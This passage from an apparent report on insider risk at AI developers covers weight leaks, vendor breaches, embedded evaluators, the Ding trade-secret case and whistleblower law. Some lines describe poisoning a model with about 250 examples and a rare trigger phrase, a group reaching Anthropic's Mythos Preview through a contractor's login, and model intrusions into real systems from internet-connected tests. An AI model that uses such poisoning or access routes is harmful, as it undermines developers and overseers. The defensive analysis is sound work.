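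Forlini calls the alleged re-entry a continued breakdown in security. That may be right, but the re-entry also gave investigators evidence. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI added one afterwards, and it filmed the October 5 visit. Letting a suspect return to a watched room is defensible if the recorder has been removed and the executives meet elsewhere, but it is riskier if the suspect can plant another device. Prosecutors say that on the same day Alfozan left a bag containing his identification and a second, similar recorder in a different room.

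Security cameras had already filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) relays prosecutors' claim that he had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and their calendars. An insider-risk team could have connected these possible warning signs only if it had a reason to look, because people at a large company walk past meeting rooms and search for them every day.

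Prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings up to September 2026, some with AI-generated transcripts, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The article wrongly says the recorder was planted on October 5, so its account warrants some caution. If the claim about the recordings is true, the September sweep came late, and more frequent sweeps of executive rooms would have been worthwhile.

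OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. His lawyers say he has been a permanent resident since 2020. If so, sharing controlled technology with him would not have been a deemed export, so export controls on foreign staff would not have helped.

Alfozan faces one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is set for January 20, 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered him held as a flight risk, then on November 24 approved his release on a $1 million bond. He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day,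 prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a hearing was due on December 3.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage or acting for Saudi Arabia. They say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country after his arrest. His lawyers respond that he had bought the family's original tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). An October filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both.

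Alfozan's lawyers later said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Judge Tse said when approving the release. Tse's caution seems sensible after what happened to Wen Ho Lee.

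An employer doesn't have to establish motive before it acts. Planting a recorder in a meeting room would justify dismissal no matter who was meant to hear the recordings. If the company tells its staff that it dismissed the employee for planting the recorder, they also have less reason to suspect their other Saudi colleagues.

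## Contractors, vendors, cloud staff and outside testers

An insider-risk program depends on personnel records and on what managers and colleagues notice. An AI developer has little of this information about people who work for another company, because that company hires, vets and supervises them, even though the developer gives them access. If Kessler, the fictional engineer who stole model weights, had worked for a cloud company, the developer might never have heard about the feuds or the divorce.

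| Group | What they can usually reach | Most likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data-labeling workers | Answers from unreleased models, and instructions that reveal what the developer wants to improve | Leaking a training method or writing poisoned examples |
| Software suppliers | Anything their program can read on the developer's machines, including passwords | Passing on an attacker's malicious code |
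| Cloud and data-center administrators | The servers that store and run the weights | Copying weights or shutting down a service |
| Early-access customers | An unreleased model, and sometimes its weights | Sharing the model with others |
| Safety evaluators | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, and internal test results | Revealing secrets or misusing a model |

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

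The two best-known leaks of model weights happened after developers gave the files to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another.

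Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers send questions, but many researchers wanted to examine the model's internals or retrain it, which is much easier with the weights in hand. It is unclear how much damage the leak did. Two US senators wrote to Meta that June about the risk of fraud and other abuse, while many programmers and academics used the leaked model for legitimate work. In July Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor for anyone to download. LLaMA was far weaker than today's frontier models, so its leak is poor evidence of what would happen if a developer lost the weights of one of those.

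In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mensch didn't demand its removal but suggested that the poster credit Mistral.

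Companies such as banks often want a model's weights so they can use the model without sending their data to the developer. Once a customer has the weights, the developer's limits on outgoing data no longer protect that copy. A thief needs only to get past the customer's security, which the developer didn't design and may never have inspected.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In spring 2026 it confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reports that a hacking group had planted code in LiteLLM to collect login details, and that Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including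 source code, and published samples.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The attack came from outside, so it isn't evidence that data workers are dishonest. But a firm like Mercor has to know a good deal about how its customers train their models, and one breach can expose several rival developers because they use the same firm.

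A developer could reduce this kind of risk by waiting a few days before installing updates to outside software. Someone removed the malicious code from LiteLLM within hours of its discovery, so a short wait would probably have helped. But waiting would also delay updates that fix flaws.

A dishonest data worker could poison training data, which would be harder to detect than copying files. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a model during pretraining. If the same number were enough for fine-tuning, someone writing 20 a day could produce them in less than three weeks. Having a second firm check random samples would help, though a few checks could easily miss a rare trigger phrase.

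### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and limited it to about 40 companies. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, says the early-access program restricted the model to partner and vendor environments "with strong access controls". With early access, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

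A small group from a private online forum started using the model the same day. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the group used the login of a forum member whose employer did evaluation work for Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed the model's online location partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, another vendor.

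The group was still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for hacking, and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied the model's weights.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. The earlier formula for compromised staff supports this. If 50 people at each company had access, and each had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a contractor's login reaching an online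 forum is weak evidence for that.

### Controlling access for other companies' staff

A developer can require contractors to work on its own laptops and servers, so that it can log, limit and cut off their access without waiting for the vendor to notice a problem. This is expensive, and a data worker with four clients might need a separate laptop for each. In the United States, a developer that closely directs another firm's workers may also become legally responsible for them as a joint employer, which gives its lawyers a reason to have it avoid supervising them closely.

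Each person also needs an individual account. If a vendor's staff share one login, the log can't show who did what, and the developer can't suspend one person without stopping everyone's work. Hardware keys make accounts harder to lend, although a willing contractor can still enter questions for friends. The developer could check for use that doesn't fit the contractor's assignment. Such checks might have exposed the Mythos group sooner.

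Watermarking helps trace a leaked file. Suppose a developer gives its weights to 40 customers. Six binary digits allow 64 different numbers, so it can assign each customer its own, such as 010110. For each digit, it secretly picks 1,000 of the model's billions of weights and changes them very slightly, up for a 1 and down for a 0. If a copy appears online, the developer compares it with the original and reads off the number. Even if compression reversed 40% of the changes, the majority for each digit would almost certainly still be right.

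Customers who compare their copies could find the differences and blur them. Heavy retraining could also blur them. A watermark identifies the customer but not the employee who leaked the model, and only after the leak. Mistral's watermark didn't stop anyone from downloading the model.

Contracts can require a vendor to vet its staff, report breaches within a day, allow inspections and get permission before using subcontractors. These terms give the vendor a reason to be careful, but the threat of damages is limited by what the vendor can pay. A firm with $10 million in assets couldn't compensate a developer for the theft of a model that cost $200 million to train.

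Cloud administrators are especially hard to supervise because a developer may not know their names. The developer can encrypt stored weights and keep the key in a device that the cloud company can't open, so a technician who takes home a failed drive can't read them. Confidential computing extends this protection to weights in use. The cloud company's staff could still switch off the servers, so the developer may want a second host for its most important services. There is no well-known public case of a cloud administrator stealing a frontier model, but few outsiders would be able to find out about one.

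### Why safety evaluators need deep access

A developer has good security reasons to restrict safety evaluators' access, but may also want to do so because their findings could embarrass it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine all the model's internals and retrain it.

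Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They also need time, and Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally.

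Access to documents matters too. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used unpublished material to review part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". A reader with only the public report would have had trouble finding that mistake.

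Outside testing also carries security risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use a model without safeguards to carry out a cyberattack, or work out details of its architecture from its word probabilities. An evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Testers can also make ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four intrusions by the company's models into real systems to tests that one outside partner built and that were accidentally connected to the internet.

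Charnock and colleagues think these risks are manageable. An interface can let evaluators study a model's internals without giving them the weights, and temporary accounts can expire when the work ends. Evaluators can also take precautions with their own staff. In February, METR (2026) described giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and showing its answers only to the researchers testing it. METR also checks applicants' backgrounds and trains new staff with mock questioning. These precautions matter more now that METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

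### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies announced that evaluators would work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six staff use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

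A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of them have published detailed terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Staff and time | What they can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
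| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools and information | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected safety tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

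METR will begin its work at OpenAI by searching for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment, but welcomes the choice of all four organizations.

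In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow assignments and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

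One way to judge a restriction is to ask whether the company would still want it if the findings were favorable. Keeping evaluators out of Slack probably passes this test, since the messages contain many secrets and private conversations unrelated to safety. OpenAI could still let them search the channels relevant to their assignment. Its right to screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest is also reasonable, though it could use that right to keep out a critic.

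The rules on interviews are harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This protects few secrets, because the evaluators are already working under confidentiality rules, and it could discourage an employee from mentioning a problem. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. That guards against rumors, but it lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo Research can at least tell readers when this happens.

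The first report from inside Anthropic shows how much evidence redaction can remove. METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

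Anthropic's explanation that the evidence could help rival developers is plausible, since the report covers how fast Anthropic improves its models. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. Someone independent of both could read the full text and make that decision instead. Transluce has part of this safeguard at OpenAI, because it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will give that committee an unredacted report. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

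## Departing employees and trade-secret cases

Employees decide when to leave and may prepare for months before telling anyone, so a developer cannot set their accounts to expire on a known date, as it can with an evaluator's. CERT, the Carnegie Mellon University center behind the artificial dataset described earlier, has also studied real thefts and found that more than half of the insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within a month of leaving.

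The timing makes sense because people who are leaving will soon lose their access, and many have a new employer or start-up that could use what they know. CERT also found that many thieves had helped create what they took and felt it was partly theirs. But the figure may exaggerate the pattern, because employers look hardest at the records of people who have just left. It also includes people who had already been copying files for a year and took one more in their final week.

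Even so, reviewing departing employees takes little staff time. If 15% of a 5,000-person company leaves each year, and an analyst spends two hours on each person's recent data transfers, the reviews take 1,500 hours, or about one analyst's working year.

### What a sound exit involves

When someone resigns, the company should immediately remove their access to model weights and unpublished methods. They can usually keep access to email and ordinary documents until their last day. If the company dismisses someone, it should cut off all their access during the meeting in which it tells them.

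After a company closes a departing AI researcher's main account, the researcher may still have access through keys to cloud services, passwords shared with a team, or AI agents running under their name. A company that has recorded every permission it granted can find these in minutes.

The company then collects the laptop, phone, badge and hardware key. It should copy the laptop's contents before reissuing it, because wiping it could destroy the only evidence of a theft. The company should also review the person's uploads, use of storage drives and downloads of code. Going back ninety days seems a reasonable minimum, and a year would be better for anyone who knew important algorithmic secrets.

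In a final meeting, the company lists the projects that remain confidential, asks the employee to return any copies, and asks for a signature. The signature makes a later claim of misunderstanding much less believable, although it doesn't recover any files the employee kept. Managers should explain that everyone goes through the same review, because people will give less notice if leaving feels like an accusation.

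All of this starts only once the company knows that someone is leaving, and by then a thief may have finished.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helped AI chips run efficiently in its data centers. His job gave him permission to read much of what he later took. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes his conduct and Google's controls.

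| Date | What Ding did | Control that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account | Data loss prevention and transfer logs |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up | Disclosure of outside work |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | Reporting of remote work abroad |
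| By May 30, 2023 | Founded his own AI company, Zhisuan | Disclosure of outside work |
| December 2, 2023 | Uploaded more files while in China | Data loss prevention, which worked this time |
| December 4, 6 and 8 | Had a colleague scan his badge at Google while he was in China | Comparison of badge scans with login locations |
| December 8 | Signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies | A search of his earlier transfers |
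| December 26 | Resigned, giving January 5 as his last day | An immediate exit review |

The first uploads continued until May 2023. Ding's notes-app method helped him avoid immediate detection, as did his slow pace. The Courthouse News article *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. That averages fewer than four documents a day, which might not look unusual for an engineer. A rule that flagged repeated transfers to any personal account, whatever the content, would have had a better chance of catching him. Google logged employees' file transfers but didn't discover these uploads until 19 months after they began.

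Google's employment agreement barred staff from conflicting outside business, but Ding never told Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan. Rongshu had offered him about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. A Zhisuan document from that week included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

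Google also had software that raised an alert when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places. It's unclear why this didn't expose Ding. He may not have logged in on the days when his colleague scanned the badge, or he may have hidden his location. The colleague was one of his former interns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). A former intern might find it hard to refuse a senior engineer, so training should make it clear that lending a badge or scanning someone else's is reportable.

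Google's best opportunity came on December 8, after it detected the new upload. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. He then signed the deletion statement, which Google accepted, apparently without searching his earlier transfers. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. He also downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

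His resignation didn't trigger a suspension either. Google cut off his access about three days later, after learning of the Beijing conference. It then searched his network history, found the old uploads, and saw the badge scans on security video. Staff collected his laptop and phone on January 4, and the FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight. Google could have searched his network history on December 8, before he made the final download.

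### How theft differs from economic espionage

US law defines a trade secret as information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Prosecutors charged Ding with two crimes for each of seven categories of trade secrets.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or an organization or agent it controls |
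| What the accused must know or intend | That the theft will injure the owner | That the theft will benefit the foreign government, organization or agent |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

Selling secrets to a private company in China is theft, but it isn't automatically espionage. The evidence of a government link was stronger in the case of Walter Liew, a California businessman who sold the chemical company DuPont's method for making a white pigment to firms owned by the Chinese state. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* describes how an appeals court upheld his conviction.

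Ding's lawyers mainly argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. They said more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, and the company labeled confidential material inconsistently. Prosecutors said Google had restricted the secrets in the charges to people whose jobs required them. The jury sided with the prosecutors, but the argument gives AI developers another reason to practice least privilege. A company that lets everyone read its training methods may find it harder to show that they are trade secrets.

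### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

The espionage convictions failed because of timing. When he stole the secrets, Ding had to intend or know that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, and prosecutors argued at trial that he stole them between May 2022 and April 2023. Their best evidence of a government link came from later in 2023, when Zhisuan planned to sell services to state-controlled organizations and Ding applied to a talent program. Prosecutors replied that he could have had this plan from the start. They also argued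 that his December 2023 download was part of the same crime, but Chhabria objected that they hadn't presented it to the jury as a theft.

On August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". But wanting a government as a customer is different from stealing on its behalf, and the judge saw no sign that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government.

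Chhabria sentenced him on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and Business Today (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, report the same sentence length and restitution of nearly $190,000. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today gives it as $25,000.

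Ding's sentence is short compared with some others. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took files on missile-detection technology, received 46 months for a single count of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But Gong's files had direct military uses, while Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

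Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Beijing investor MiraclePlus and three entities tied to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

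The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the espionage acquittal didn't prevent its use. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian businessman and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions can hurt an investor that no American court can reach. They may also make other investors ask where a founder's technology came from. Beijing objected strongly to the October sanctions.

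It's unclear whether anyone besides Ding saw the files. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the material as "still gone", but Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell it. The FBI seized Ding's devices and searched his accounts before he could leave the country, but by then he had had more than a year to share the files.

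### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who planned to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had admitted taking secrets about its Grok chatbot. Within about a week, a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor.

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff and encouraging them to bring secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports, she found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

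The revised complaint focused on how OpenAI had recruited Li, and Lin permanently dismissed it on June 15. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she considered it routine to ask candidates about past projects and work out where they would fit best. If such questions counted as encouraging theft, almost any interview could lead to a lawsuit. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

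The dismissal didn't decide whether Li took anything. The suit against Li seems to have had no publicly reported outcome by early December 2026.

Employers can take practical lessons from Lin's ruling. An interviewer may ask a researcher to describe a problem they solved, but shouldn't press for unpublished numbers or code. The employer should also tell each recruit in writing not to bring any files, and have someone to consult if a recruit starts explaining a former employer's secret.

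### What a worker may take along

Departing employees may use their general skill and experience in a new job, including skill they gained at their former employer's expense, but they may not take its documents. What they remember is harder to classify, because many courts protect a memorized secret just as they would a written one.

| What an AI engineer might take to a new job | Likely legal position |
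|---|---|
| Skill at finding faults in training runs | Free to use |
| A method from a published paper | Free to use, unless a patent covers it |
| Notes or code from the old job | Must stay behind, even if the engineer wrote them |
| An unpublished training recipe, remembered exactly | Probably protected |
| Knowledge that an expensive experiment failed | Disputed |

Knowledge of failed experiments is an especially awkward problem when employees leave AI developers. An engineer who knows that a method failed after $5 million of training can hardly recommend it to a new employer, and steering colleagues away from it could save the new employer that money. American law can treat such knowledge as a trade secret, but proving that someone used it would be difficult, because the only evidence might be that the new employer never tried the method.

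Engineers also can't assume that the judge will separately instruct the jury on the difference between skill and trade secrets. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Liew* (2017), the appeals court held that the trial judge could refuse the "general knowledge" instruction that Liew's lawyers wanted.

### Noncompete agreements and garden leave

A noncompete agreement bars someone from joining a rival for a set time after leaving, so the old employer doesn't have to prove that a particular secret reached the rival. California has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872, and since 2024 state law has voided them there even if the employee signed elsewhere. The main exceptions involve people selling a business or leaving a partnership. An engineer at a San Francisco developer can therefore join a competitor right after resigning.

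In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most noncompetes nationwide. A Texas court blocked the rule, and the agency stopped defending it in September 2025, so the law still varies by state. Massachusetts, for example, generally allows noncompetes of up to a year if the employer pays at least half the person's salary or provides something else the two sides agreed on.

Garden leave is common in Britain. An employee who resigns stays on the payroll for a notice period, usually at home and without access to the company's systems. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff away from competitors for up to a year. In California a company can offer to pay someone to stay home, but it probably can't stop them from resigning sooner and joining a rival.

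Garden leave suits secrets that people carry in their heads, because those lose value with time. If better methods still halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, six months of ordinary progress would reduce the computing power a rival needs by about 40%, and some of what a departing engineer remembered would be out of date. Garden leave does nothing about a copied file that the engineer has already sent to someone.

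Noncompetes also restrict honest people, who are the vast majority. After Michigan accidentally made noncompetes enforceable in 1985, its inventors became about 8% less likely to change jobs, relative to inventors in states that still refused to enforce them, according to a 2009 study by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming. Many economists credit California's ban with helping Silicon Valley grow, because new companies could hire experienced people. If noncompetes were enforceable, a developer that wanted them to protect its secrets would also find it harder to hire from other companies.

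### What a lawsuit cannot undo

Suing works best when the suspected recipient of the trade secrets is rich, nearby and easy to identify. In 2018 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, settled its trade-secret suit against Uber for Uber shares worth about $245 million. Former Waymo engineer Anthony Levandowski was later sentenced to 18 months for what the judge called the "biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

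Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that trade-secret suits often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is beyond the reach of American courts. If Ding had caught his flight, Zhisuan would have had little reason to obey an order from a court in San Francisco.

A lawsuit can also spread knowledge of the secret. The company has to describe what it lost precisely enough for the other side to respond. A judge can restrict who reads the description, but the rival's lawyers and technical experts usually have to see it. A court also can't make a researcher forget a training method. If someone has posted the secret publicly, it generally stops being a trade secret, and another company that finds it online may be free to use it.

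The most useful court order in a trade-secret case usually comes in the first few days, and can require the former employee to hand over devices, stay out of a particular project and stop sharing files. To get it, the company needs specific evidence, such as a list of uploads with dates and destinations. A company that wiped the employee's laptop on their last day, or never looked at the transfer logs, may not have that evidence.

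## Whistleblowing, dissent, and the cost of security to hiring and research

Transfer logs can help a company prove a theft, but they can look much the same when an employee is collecting evidence against the company. A whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing by their own organization, may copy files they don't usually need, contact outsiders late at night and distrust management. Monitoring software would flag this behavior whatever the reason for it, and the people who read the alerts work for the company the whistleblower is accusing.

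Government insider-risk programs have had the same difficulty. In 2014 Senator Chuck Grassley told the Senate that his staff had asked the FBI how its program would avoid targeting whistleblowers. By his account, the program's head said whistleblowers would have to "register" and then walked out of the briefing. Grassley later sponsored a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

Three questions help distinguish a whistleblower from a thief: who received the information, how much the person took, and whether they had permission to see it. These are mostly the same as the legal criteria, and they are more useful than asking about motive, since people can report a real danger out of spite.

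### The OpenAI disputes of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

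Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released most of them from the promise.

OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, that April over an alleged leak. In a June podcast, he said he had written a memo in 2023 that called the company's protection against foreign theft badly inadequate. He later sent it to board members, and human resources gave him a warning. The alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said someone at OpenAI told him the memo was why the company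 had dismissed him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Aschenbrenner said he had sent an internal document outside the company, which OpenAI could reasonably call a leak. He could also reasonably suspect that a less troublesome employee would have kept the job. Outsiders haven't seen the document or the dismissal file, so they can't tell how much his security memo contributed to his dismissal.

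In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate. That autumn, it published its policy on raising concerns.

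According to Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger laws, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate it. SB 53, in force since January 2026, made that law more useful at AI developers by giving them new rules to follow. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bars developers of the largest models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires those with annual revenue above $500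 million to follow their published safety plans. Any employee who reasonably believes the company broke these rules can report it.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken, but only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, argues that this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety and might include security staff, but that a court may have to decide.

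The danger must be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes control.

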